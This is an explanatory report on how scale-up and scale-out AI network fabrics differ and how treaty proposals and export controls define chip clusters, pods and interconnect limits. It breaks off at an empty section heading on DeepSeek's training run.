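# Where a scale-up domain ends in converging AI network fabrics

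## What scale-up and scale-out networks are

Large AI models run on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Two kinds of network connect these chips. A scale-up network links a limited group of accelerators at speeds high enough that software can treat them as nearly one machine. A scale-out network is slower and more general, and it links many such groups into a cluster. NVIDIA's NVLink is the best-known scale-up network, while scale-out networks mostly use InfiniBand or Ethernet. A network's links, switches, chip interfaces and protocols make up its fabric, and the accelerators on one scale-up fabric form a scale-up domain.

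Engineers care how large a domain is because its size affects how fast a model trains and runs. Size also matters for policy, because some proposals for limiting AI training would cap the number of accelerators in a tightly linked group. Such a cap needs a rule for where one group ends and the next begins. No treaty with this kind of cap is in force.

### Why developers split a model

A large model needs many chips, both to fit in memory and to finish training in a reasonable time, and the second requires far more of them. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) estimated both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 810 GB. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, and if software can use four fifths of that, holding the model takes 13 GPUs. Training takes more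 memory because it also stores a gradient for each parameter, which records how the parameter should change, and several other running values. At 16 bytes per parameter, the count rises to 102 GPUs. Training the model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 60 days, with the chips at 40% of their peak speed, would take 18,478 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000, so the estimate is about right.

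There are two kinds of network because some chips need to communicate much more often than others. Roughly 102 of the 18,478 chips can hold one copy of the model, and they have to work together on every token. The rest hold further copies, which train on different text and only need to combine their results now and then. Meta's published layout for Llama used 128 GPUs for each copy.

### What the chips send each other

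Developers divide the work in four ways, and usually combine several of them.

In data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. Before every update, the accelerators add up the gradients from all the copies so that the copies stay identical. This step is called an all-reduce, and it is a collective operation, meaning a communication step in which a whole group takes part.

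Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers. One accelerator computes the first few layers and passes its output (the activations) to the accelerator with the next few. Gradients later travel back along the same route, so only accelerators with adjacent groups of layers exchange data.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several accelerators, so that each performs part of the same matrix multiplication. Each then has only a partial result, so the group must run an all-reduce before any can continue. A basic implementation needs two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and two more on the backward pass, when it computes the gradients.

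Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. A layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight out of 256 experts per token. Tokens have to travel to their experts and back. This communication pattern is called all-to-all because every accelerator may have data to send to every other.

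*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) quantified all four with a deliberately tiny model of 12 layers and 128 million parameters. The experiments used groups of eight GPUs and mini-batches of 32,768 tokens.

| Parallelism | What travels | How often | Data in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per mini-batch, at each boundary | 50 MB each way |
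| Tensor | Activations | Four times per layer: every 1.5 ms going forward, every 3 ms going back | 50 MB each time |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Four times per expert layer | about 44 MB each time |

The intervals differ much more than the amounts in the last column. For one parameter update, eight GPUs under pure data parallelism run a single all-reduce over 256 MB. Under pure tensor parallelism, the same eight GPUs run 768 all-reduces (four in each of 12 layers, for each of the 16 mini-batches in an update), over about 39 GB in total. That is about 150 times as much data, though the ratio is specific to this small model.

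Network delay matters as much as the volume of data. Tensor parallelism runs an all-reduce hundreds of times per update, and the next piece of the layer cannot start until each one finishes, so any delay on the network holds up all eight GPUs. Data parallelism is less sensitive to delay because the backward pass produces gradients layer by layer, and software can send the first ones while the GPUs are still computing the rest.

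Data parallelism can work even over slow links. Avesani and colleagues also ran it on seven GPUs, each in its own machine, over links of 10 gigabits per second, about an eightieth of the speed of a current AI network card. The seven GPUs processed text 4.7 times as fast as one, and the all-reduce took up about a quarter of each step. They warn against applying these figures to modern clusters, and their model was about the size of GPT-2, so it had few gradients to send. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow on such links, because a single 50 MB transfer would take about 40 ms, compared with the 1.5 ms between one all-reduce and the next.

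NVIDIA's *MoE Training Optimization* ranks the communication load of tensor parallelism as high, of expert and pipeline parallelism as medium, and of data parallelism as low. It recommends keeping tensor and expert parallelism inside the fast domain and using pipeline parallelism across servers. The order is similar when a trained model answers users. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) reports the most traffic under tensor parallelism and the least under pipeline parallelism. Meta served Llama 3.1 405B with tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server and pipeline parallelism between two servers.

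Expert parallelism follows the rule less strictly. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), it can require far less communication than tensor parallelism, and a large expert group can extend beyond NVLink onto InfiniBand with some loss of speed. Xu and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 with expert groups of 64 GPUs, each spread over eight servers. So engineers would prefer to keep this traffic inside the fast domain, but a developer without a large enough domain can still train a strong model.

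### InfiniBand, Ethernet and the links inside a server

The parts of a server normally connect through PCI Express. GPUs can exchange data over it, but they share it with processors, storage and network cards, and its current sixth generation carries at most about 128 GB/s in each direction. NVLink gives GPUs a separate, direct connection to each other.

Traffic that leaves the server goes through a network card. In conventional networking, the operating system handles every transfer and copies the data several times, which is too slow for AI clusters. These clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. InfiniBand, a network that comes from supercomputing, has RDMA built in. Ethernet, the standard network of offices and data centres, gained it through an addition called RoCE,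 whose second version wraps the transfers in ordinary internet packets so they can cross routers.

Standard Ethernet tolerates uneven delays, which slow collective operations because every participant has to wait for the slowest one. NVIDIA therefore sells both InfiniBand and Spectrum-X, an Ethernet variant for AI. *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, an article by Shainer on NVIDIA's blog, reports that Spectrum-X reaches 95% of its nominal data rate in very large systems, compared with about 60% for standard Ethernet. Those figures come from the seller, but much of the industry is working on the underlying problem.

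### One rack from end to end

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 shows scale-up and scale-out networks at their most distinct. It is a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and draws up to 142 kilowatts.

The GPUs sit in 18 compute trays. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four GPUs, two Grace processors and storage for an operating system in each tray. Each tray is therefore a node, a complete computer with its own host processors. Nine switch trays sit between the compute trays, each with two NVLink switch chips, for a total of 18 chips. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, through a copper backplane of more than 5,000 cables. Any GPU can thus reach any other in the rack by crossing one switch chip, and it has 18 such routes. The switches are non-blocking, meaning all 72 GPUs can send at full speed at once. NVIDIA gives the total bandwidth as 130 TB/s.

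Each GPU has 288 GB of memory. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take 29 of these GPUs by the same formula that gave 102 H100s, not counting memory for activations, so one copy of a very large model now fits comfortably inside one domain.

Xu and colleagues estimate that finishing the training run in 60 days would take 8,125 of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, a slightly older chip, enough to fill 113 racks of 72. For traffic between racks, each compute tray has four ConnectX-8 network cards, which makes 72 in the rack, one per GPU. Each card runs at 800 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's enterprise design connects them to Ethernet switches, and NVIDIA's own DGX version of the rack uses InfiniBand. Each tray also has a BlueField-3 card, which connects to a separate network for storage and management. The accelerators do not use that network to exchange gradients or activations.

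NVIDIA's *Appendix B* describes a scale-out network that uses 44 large Ethernet switches to connect the ConnectX-8 cards in eight racks, which hold 576 GPUs in total. In 2025, Microsoft built a larger cluster on its Azure cloud, with 64 racks and 4,608 GPUs, using NVLink within each rack and InfiniBand between racks.

### Counting bandwidth

The drop in bandwidth at the edge of the rack is easy to misjudge because vendors use different conventions for scale-up and scale-out figures.

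NVIDIA advertises 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each Blackwell Ultra GPU, from 18 links at 100 GB/s each. That figure adds both directions together, so the GPU can send 900 GB/s while receiving another 900 GB/s. Network card speeds are given in bits and count only one direction. An 800 Gbit/s card therefore carries 100 GB/s each way, and the GPU has nine times as much bandwidth inside the scale-up domain as out of it. Comparing 1.8 TB/s with 100 GB/s wrongly doubles that ratio to eighteen to one, and also confusing bits with bytes brings it down to little more than two to one. NVIDIA itself mistakenly lists the 800 Gbit/s cards as "800 GB/s", which is eight times too fast.

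Per-accelerator bandwidth is the data one accelerator can send per second, so the one-way figure is the correct one. The rack's 130 TB/s is also a two-way total. Its one-way bandwidth is about 65 TB/s, compared with 7.2 TB/s through all 72 network cards.

### From eight GPUs to a rack

NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016, and for most of the time since then a domain has been the inside of one server.

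| System | Introduced | GPUs in one NVLink domain | NVLink bandwidth per GPU, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | 2016 | 8 | 80 GB/s |
| DGX-2 | 2018 | 16 | 150 GB/s |
| Eight-GPU Hopper server | 2022 | 8 | 450 GB/s |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 900 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s |

The first of these networks had no switch. NVIDIA wired the eight GPUs of the DGX-1 directly to one another in a partial mesh, and pairs without a direct link had to use PCI Express. The NVSwitch chip removed that limitation in 2018. NVIDIA (2018) described the chip as "not a general networking device" and said its job was to make traffic from many GPUs look like traffic from one. In NVIDIA's comparison with two eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand, 16 GPUs connected by NVSwitch ran all-reduce with more bandwidth and less delay, and the advantage was clearest for small messages.

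The large jump in domain size came with the GB200 NVL72, which extended the domain from a single server to a full rack. NVIDIA had announced larger NVLink systems before, such as the DGX GH200 in 2023, but the 72-GPU rack became its standard product. Its successor also has 72 GPUs and doubles the speed to 3.6 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions (*Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). NVIDIA still sells eight-GPU servers and uses the same Blackwell Ultra chip in both forms, so the chip model alone does not determine whether a GPU belongs to a domain of eight or 72.

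The last column also shows that scale-out bandwidth now exceeds the scale-up bandwidth of nine years earlier. The scale-out card in a GB300 rack carries 100 GB/s per GPU, while NVLink carried 80 GB/s per GPU in 2016.

*Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters* (Vallis, 2025), which gives the view from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, explains what keeps a scale-up domain within one rack. The number of ports on a switch chip limits how many GPUs one level of switches can join. Copper cable loses signal quickly with distance, and all of it has to fit in the rack. Vallis's starting point is a rack with 2,592 high-speed lanes; a 144-GPU version with 72 lanes per GPU would need 10,368. A second level of switches would get around the port limit, but in Vallis's example it triples the number of switches. These cost and engineering limits change as switches and optics improve.

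### Loose terms and a plain picture

The industry has no agreed definition of scale-up and scale-out networks. Xu and colleagues, who include engineers from Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, write that the terminology is "not yet fully standardized". They define a domain as a set of endpoints that can all reach each other under one scheme of addressing, routing and management. A domain can span several racks, but they count its fabric as scale-up only if it is fast enough for the workload. Shainer describes scaling up as happening inside the rack. Avesani and colleagues separate scale-up from scale-out traffic at the edge of the node and place NVLink within it, which was accurate for eight-GPU servers but would split an NVL72 into 18 scale-up domains.

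These terms are sometimes used more loosely. NVIDIA calls the GB300 compute tray "a fully integrated NVLink scale-out architecture" in its own hardware guide. IntuitionLabs describes Microsoft's 4,608 GPUs as one "NVLink-connected cluster", although NVLink only connects GPUs within each of the 64 racks. Vendors have recently added a third term, scale-across, for links between separate data centres.

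The terms are used loosely, but most engineers would picture two networks, one fast and small, the other slower and large, with a sharp step between them. The GB300 NVL72 fits this picture very well. At the edge of the rack, a network card takes over from the NVLink switch, the protocol changes, and fibre replaces the copper backplane. GPUs can no longer read each other's memory directly over NVLink, bandwidth per GPU falls by a factor of nine, and tensor parallelism normally stops. Any one of these changes could define the boundary, and each would put it at 72 GPUs. The definitions agree because all the changes happen in the same place, which is not the case in a 576-GPU system NVIDIA has already announced, with a second tier of NVLink switches.

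## Where treaty proposals draw the line

Whether 576 GPUs on two tiers of NVLink switches form one group or eight matters only if a rule depends on where a group ends, and few proposals include such a rule. Some instead let a regulator or manufacturer choose a group of chips and throttle the links that leave it. A full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, sets its threshold so low that almost any AI cluster exceeds it, whatever network the chips use. Only a cap on the number of linked chips requires a definition of which links count, and the researchers who describe that cap have not settled on one.

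### The fixed set

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed the "fixed set", in which chips would leave the factory in small groups, with fast links within each group and little bandwidth to anything outside it. They were looking for technical features that could exempt chips from US export controls.

An interconnect limit, as the proposal is now usually called, caps the data rate across the edge of a pod, which is a set of accelerators with fast links inside and a defined edge. The limit relies on a difference between training and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients, while copies that answer users only receive and send text. A pod large enough to hold one copy can therefore serve users over a slow outside link, but many such pods cannot train a model together at a useful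 speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried such a limit on a small cluster in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and they credit Kulp and colleagues with introducing the idea.

The manufacturer sets the edge of a fixed set, so no one has to examine an existing machine to work out where its scale-up domain stops. The proposal still needs numbers for the size of the set and the bandwidth out of it, but a regulator can choose both.

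### The adjustable cap

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out the fixed set in more detail and describes a looser alternative. In its fixed set, each chip is allowed to exchange data only with the other chips in "a predefined pod". A protected hardware component certifies the connections, and chips shut down if they detect extra members or altered firmware. This design makes maintenance difficult because accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to keep swapping them, and each replacement must somehow join a group that is supposed to be closed.

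The alternative is an adjustable cap on either the "total number of interconnected AI chips" or the "total interconnect bandwidth between them". Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could raise the cap for an operator permitted to do larger training runs, and lower it again later.

How the first version applies depends on what counts as "interconnected". In Microsoft's Azure cluster of 64 NVL72 racks, the number of interconnected chips is 72 if only NVLink counts and 4,608 if InfiniBand does too. O'Gara and colleagues elsewhere refer to chips in "high-bandwidth configurations", which suggests a minimum speed, but they do not give one.

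The proposal's technical description also differs from its summary. The description limits how many chips each chip can communicate with, which is weaker than limiting the size of the whole group. One common way to sum gradients arranges the chips in a ring, where each exchanges data with only two neighbours, so ten thousand chips could train together under a cap of 72 partners per chip. To prevent this, each chip would have to check which group the others belong to as well as count its own partners.

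Capping total bandwidth has a different weakness, which is that it allows many more GPUs if their links are slower. The NVLink connections in one GB300 NVL72 rack add up to about 65 TB/s one way. A cluster without NVLink would reach the same total with 648 GPUs, each with 100 GB/s of network bandwidth. A cap loose enough to permit one rack would therefore also permit this cluster, which has nine times as many GPUs. The cluster would be bad at tensor parallelism across servers, but it could still be used effectively for data parallelism.

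It is also unclear which component could enforce a cap. A server's host processor has information about its own connections but may have none about the wider network, and network cards and switches only have information about the devices attached to them. Management software covers the whole network, but the operator runs it and may be able to tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that whoever issues the keys could decide which chips can work together. The H100 already has the hardware to encrypt PCI Express traffic, and they expected NVLink would need the same.

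They write, in discussing training runs spread over several sites, that if it is already "a challenge to determine the boundaries of a single cluster", finding out how many clusters took part in a run may be harder still. They also list the right pod size and outside bandwidth among their open research questions.

### Pods of about 128 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, proposes a version of the fixed set that works with chips already in use. Each chip would have "high bandwidth interconnect with only a small number of other chips", which would form its pod. The operator would install networking equipment with a physical switch that sets the pod's bandwidth to the outside at either a normal level, such as 400 Gbit/s, or a tiny fraction of it. Inspectors could check the switch in person and through security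 cameras without seeing the model, the code or the data. The switch would return to normal bandwidth periodically, perhaps every 48 hours, because loading a large model through the slow link could take months.

The pod has to be big enough to run permitted models. Scher and Thiergart note that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but that spreading a model over more chips, "perhaps around 128", makes inference much more efficient. Smaller pods would therefore make permitted inference more expensive. Pods much larger than 128 chips would be big enough for a serious training run inside a single pod, which no limit at the pod's edge can prevent.

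There is little evidence for 128 chips per pod, and the paper presents its figures as illustrative. The number in its worked example comes from Meta's training layout for Llama 3.1 405B, and it notes that little public data exists on large inference clusters. The right number also depends on the purpose of the rule. An operator that wanted to show its data centre was not even running very large models might use pods of four chips.

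A pod of 128 H100s consists of 16 eight-GPU servers, so it contains 16 scale-up domains and part of a scale-out network. The 400 Gbit/s that Scher and Thiergart give as a normal speed is 50 GB/s, a ninth of an H100's NVLink bandwidth. A 128-GPU pod fits newer hardware even less well, because it would take up one NVL72 rack and 56 of the 72 GPUs in the next, separating GPUs that share the second rack's NVLink switches. A regulator would probably round the pod size to 72 or 144 GPUs.

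Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a newer design, defines a pod by model size instead of chip count. A pod is "the minimum arrangement of machines and resources" that can serve models up to a fixed maximum size with reasonable efficiency. For a model with an estimated six trillion parameters, Lucid Computing uses one GB200 NVL72 rack as the pod. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of high-bandwidth memory, leaving room for the data the GPUs store while answering users. The pod and the NVLink domain have the same boundary here only because of the model's size. If a regulator allowed models of 20 trillion parameters, a pod would need at least two racks.

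Using "pod" in a treaty without defining it is risky because the word has several meanings. Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputing online, calls it "a colloquial term" for the size of a high-bandwidth domain. By that usage, a pod is eight GPUs for an H100 server on Azure and 72 for a GB200 rack. Some supercomputer builders, including Meta, use the word for something else. In the interconnect-limit proposals, it means whatever group of chips the regulator decides to isolate.

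### The covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains 20 definitions, the obligations of each party and a commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Article V would move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility open to inspection.

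A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above a certain size. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an NVIDIA H100, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips count as a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are "physically co-located";
- the total bandwidth between "distinct hosts/chassis" is more than 25 Gbit/s;
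- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Two eight-GPU H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so the definition does not cover them. The draft's examples of what it covers include three such servers in the same building, the GB200 NVL72, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and "every supercomputer".

The commentary explains the choice of 16. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Unregistered owners could therefore train small models but would find a banned run impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, since the drafters expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

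The proposal draws the line at 25 Gbit/s because home and office internet connections are almost always slower and the links in AI clusters are much faster. The table compares this speed, about 3.1 GB/s, with the one-way bandwidth of a single accelerator on several networks.

| Link | One-way bandwidth | Multiple of the draft's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the draft agreement | 3.1 GB/s | 1 |
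| NVLink in the DGX-1 (2016) | 80 GB/s | 26 |
| 800 Gbit/s network card | 100 GB/s | 32 |
| NVLink in an eight-GPU Hopper server | 450 GB/s | 144 |
| NVLink in a GB300 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 288 |

The gap is wider than the table shows, because the draft counts all the bandwidth between hosts, while the table lists bandwidth per accelerator. A GB300 compute tray has four network cards and can send 400 GB/s to the rest of the cluster, 128 times the 25 Gbit/s limit. Both the scale-up and scale-out networks far exceed that limit, so the draft does not need to distinguish them. The two-tier NVLink system with 576 GPUs is one covered cluster, and so is each of its racks.

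In practice the bandwidth condition rarely matters, since chips in the same place already count together. It applies to chips at separate sites, where its wording is ambiguous. Suppose seven offices each have a 10 Gbit/s connection. They form one cluster if the sum covers the whole network, which gives 70 Gbit/s, but not if it covers each pair of offices separately, which never gives more than 10 Gbit/s. "Co-located" is also undefined, although the example of three servers suggests that one building is enough. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" would include chips with no connection at all, but the drafters presumably meant "sets of interconnected chips", the phrase used in the commentary.

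These ambiguities would do limited harm because a covered cluster is not illegal. Its owner has to register it and accept monitoring, but can then keep using the chips for permitted work, so it is tolerable for the definition to cover too much. A ban on groups of more than, say, 72 linked chips would need a much more precise definition, because the same ambiguities would determine whether a data centre was breaking the treaty.

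### The 2026 amendment

The original definition counted only computing speed. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second criterion, which also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

The change responds to distributed training over the internet. Someone could secretly collect thousands of GPUs, divide them among many small sites below the limit, and have each site compute gradients on different text. The draft already prohibited this, since the sites would be "networked to perform workloads together". But inspectors who discovered one site would find only a collection of chips small enough to be legal on its own, and its owner could deny that the site was connected to any others.

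Counting memory toward the limit makes each site smaller. NVIDIA's older A100 has the same 80 GB of memory as an H100 but about a third of its computing speed. The original limit would have allowed 50 A100s at one site. Their combined 4,000 GB is enough to train a much larger model than 16 H100s could hold. The new limit allows 16 A100s. MIRI simulated large distributed training runs and found that, under the amendment, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report the operation.

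The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to untested sizes, so the exact factors are uncertain. The direction is more reliable, because more sites mean more people who know about them and more places that could be found. The amendment does not change the bandwidth condition. MIRI closed the loophole by counting what is at each site rather than defining more precisely when two sites are connected.

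### Article VII and the return of the boundary

The draft comes closer to the scale-up line in its rules on the use of registered chips. Article VII would allow the coalition's technical body to restrict bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives), both from one chip to another and between chips and "their data center network". The aim is to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. This provides a legal basis for an interconnect limit, but the article does not require one or specify a pod size or speed.

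This wording assumes that chips have links separate from the data centre's network, as they do in a GB300 NVL72. In a converged fabric, where the same links, switches or protocol serve both roles, the technical body would have to decide which traffic belongs to each role. Neither the draft nor the notes to the version of the treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain how. The notes say only that low-bandwidth cables between chips would allow inference but not training.

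Other proposals include similar powers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and verification schemes and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five, including the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's report.

None of the texts quoted here defines "scale-up domain". The draft agreement's 20 definitions do not include it, and the other proposals refer to pods, fixed sets and clusters.

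| Proposal | What sets the edge | Does it need to locate the scale-up domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The manufacturer's choice of chips | No |
| Pod with throttled links | The regulator's choice of pod size | No, though the edge may cut through a domain |
| Cap on the number of linked chips | The meaning of "linked" | Yes, if the cap is meant for fast links only |
| Cap on total bandwidth | The choice of which links to add up | Yes, if slower links are not meant to count |
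| Covered chip cluster | Computing speed, memory, location and use | No |
| Restrictions under Article VII | Rules that the technical body would write later | Only if those rules treat the two networks differently |

### Four tests for a definition

A regulator who does need to draw the line could define a scale-up domain by product, protocol, shared memory, physical extent, speed or workload. Whichever is used, the definition should cover the intended systems, be easy for an inspector to check, be hard to design around, and still work for the next generation of hardware.

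A definition of a scale-up domain can be too narrow or too broad. If a domain ends at the edge of a node, an NVL72 becomes 18 separate domains of four GPUs, and a cap of 16 would not restrict it. If a domain includes every chip that can exchange data with the others, the whole of Microsoft's 4,608-GPU cluster is one domain, and so is almost any other data centre. A useful definition has to work for both of these systems and for machines like the CloudMatrix 384 that are neither a single rack nor an ordinary cluster.

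Whether an inspector can check a definition depends on what evidence it requires. An inspector with access to the building can count chips, follow cables and look at the position of a switch without access to the operator's secrets. Establishing that chips are "networked to perform workloads together" requires evidence about what they are computing. Settings in firmware or management software are easier to check than workloads but less reliable than hardware, since an inspector can read them but the operator may be able to change them after the visit.

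One test of a definition is how much money or training speed an operator would lose by rearranging a system so that the rule no longer applies. This loss has rarely been estimated. For MIRI's amendment, the estimate is that avoiding the rule would nearly double the cost and require five times as many sites. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cheap evasion in which tampering with a few devices might be enough to carry averaged gradients between two pods that are supposed to be separate, while all the other chips stay within the rules. A definition also fails this test if a vendor can escape it by renaming a product or changing a connector.

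Fixed numerical limits can become outdated as hardware improves. The 25 Gbit/s limit should last fairly well, since it depends more on ordinary internet connections than on AI chips. The 1,280 GB memory limit is more likely to become outdated. It equals the memory of 16 H100s, but five Blackwell Ultra GPUs already exceed it, so it now covers a single server with eight of them. To allow for such changes, the draft lets the head of the technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. A definition tied to a particular network design may be harder to update than a number, because it may need to be rewritten altogether.

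The tests can conflict. The test "networked to perform workloads together" would apply to any future hardware and is hard to design around, but an inspector cannot tell from the cables whether hardware meets it. A count of the GPUs attached to one NVLink switch system is easy to check today, but a developer could escape it by using a different protocol.

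## How export controls drew earlier lines

Regulators writing export controls faced a version of this problem long before AI clusters existed. A government that restricts sales of powerful computers also has to stop buyers from importing many weaker ones and linking them, so it must decide when linked machines count as one computer. Two rules are useful precedents. One, still in force, covers equipment that joins separate computers. The other, a US limit on how fast an AI chip could exchange data with other chips, lasted about a year.

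### Equipment that joins computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of some 40 states that agree on a list of sensitive goods and restrict exports of them under their own laws. One item, 4A003.g in the American and European numbering, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external interconnections. It applies if a link can carry more than 2 GB/s in one direction. A note exempts internal interconnection equipment such as buses and backplanes, passive equipment, and the controllers that connect a computer to a network or a communications channel.

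The limit used to be 1.25 GB/s, the speed of 10-gigabit Ethernet, and the older wording did not specify a link or a direction. Both the old and current limits are low by today's standards. A single 25 Gbit/s Ethernet port carries 3.1 GB/s, so most data-centre links exceed the current limit and nearly every case depends on the exemptions.

Measuring bandwidth per link also makes the scale-up network look slower than the scale-out network. One NVLink connection in a GB300 NVL72 carries 50 GB/s one way, half as much as one of the rack's network cards. NVLink is faster only when all 18 of a GPU's connections are added together.

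Whether 4A003.g applies to an NVL72 depends on whether the rack counts as one computer or 18. If it counts as one, its NVLink switches are internal equipment and therefore exempt. NVIDIA sells the rack as a single system, and the connections between trays run through a backplane, which the note explicitly exempts. But each compute tray is also a complete computer. If the rack counts as 18 computers, the switch trays are external equipment that combines their performance over links 25 times as fast as the limit.

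A neighbouring item, which covers computers above a certain speed, favours the first reading. To calculate that speed, exporters must add together processors that work simultaneously and share memory, meaning that any processor can reach any memory location through hardware alone. They leave out combinations joined by a local area network or by any connection that software implements. An NVL72 can reasonably be counted as one computer under this test because its GPUs can read each other's memory over NVLink, though this is not certain, since software has to set up access between trays before the hardware can use it. Several racks joined by InfiniBand do not count as one computer.

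Export law already contains a boundary close to the one most engineers would draw. But the speed calculation is little use for AI, because it counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, and AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

These rules also classify equipment by its design instead of its current use. An assembly for combining processors is exempt if the largest configuration in its product family stays below the speed limit. A treaty could similarly classify NVLink switches by the largest domain they support. An inspector could then work from product documents, but a switch designed for 576 GPUs would count as a 576-GPU switch even in a rack of 72.

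US officials have considered measuring the interconnect itself. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), by the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced the 64-bit formula. It lists alternatives suggested since 1999, including a count of processors and formulas that accounted for interconnect bandwidth. The bureau objected that all of them "raised definitional problems" or required even more confidential data from vendors. It also set the speed limit high enough to release clusters of ordinary computers from controls, partly because China had already built some of the world's fastest machines that way.

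### A bandwidth limit for each chip

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security used interconnect bandwidth to control exports of individual chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800. The second was that the chip's inputs and outputs could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions but excluding connections to volatile memory.

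This rule did not have to define a group of chips, because it applied to each chip regardless of how many others the buyer linked to it. It was also easy to check, because the bureau assumed that both figures were the highest ones the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing down the links and leaving the processor alone. NVIDIA did this with two chips for the Chinese market. It announced the A800, a version of the A100, about a month after the rule came out, and the H800, a version of the H100, in 2023.

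| Chip | Processing score | NVLink, both directions | NVLink, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

PCI Express also counts towards the total, but it brings the H800 to only 528 GB/s. NVIDIA could therefore sell China a chip with more than three times the score in the rule. The H800 still came in servers of eight connected by NVLink, so the scale-up domain stayed the same size, but the drop in bandwidth at its edge became smaller. With a 400 Gbit/s network card for each GPU, bandwidth falls by a factor of four at the edge of an H800 server, compared with nine for an H100.

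The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence for chips that score at least 4,800, including the A800 and H800, however slow their links are. Chips that score at least 1,600 also need a licence if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A second tier covers some weaker chips.

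The bureau said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. It said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily described the target as "chiplet workarounds that take certain chips and string them together". Both reasons imply that the 2022 limit had not held back training enough, although neither is specifically about bandwidth.

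The document is inconsistent about whether the transfer rate still applies. When one commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, the bureau replied that it "retains this parameter". But the new thresholds for controlled chips contain no transfer rate, and the Commerce Department's press release listed the removal of interconnect bandwidth among the changes.

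The bureau remained open to technical limits. In the 2023 rule, it also invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the US think tank CNAS. The report describes one option called bandwidth bottlenecking, which resembles O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap on the number of linked chips, with the exporter adjusting the number.

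### DeepSeek's training run on H800s

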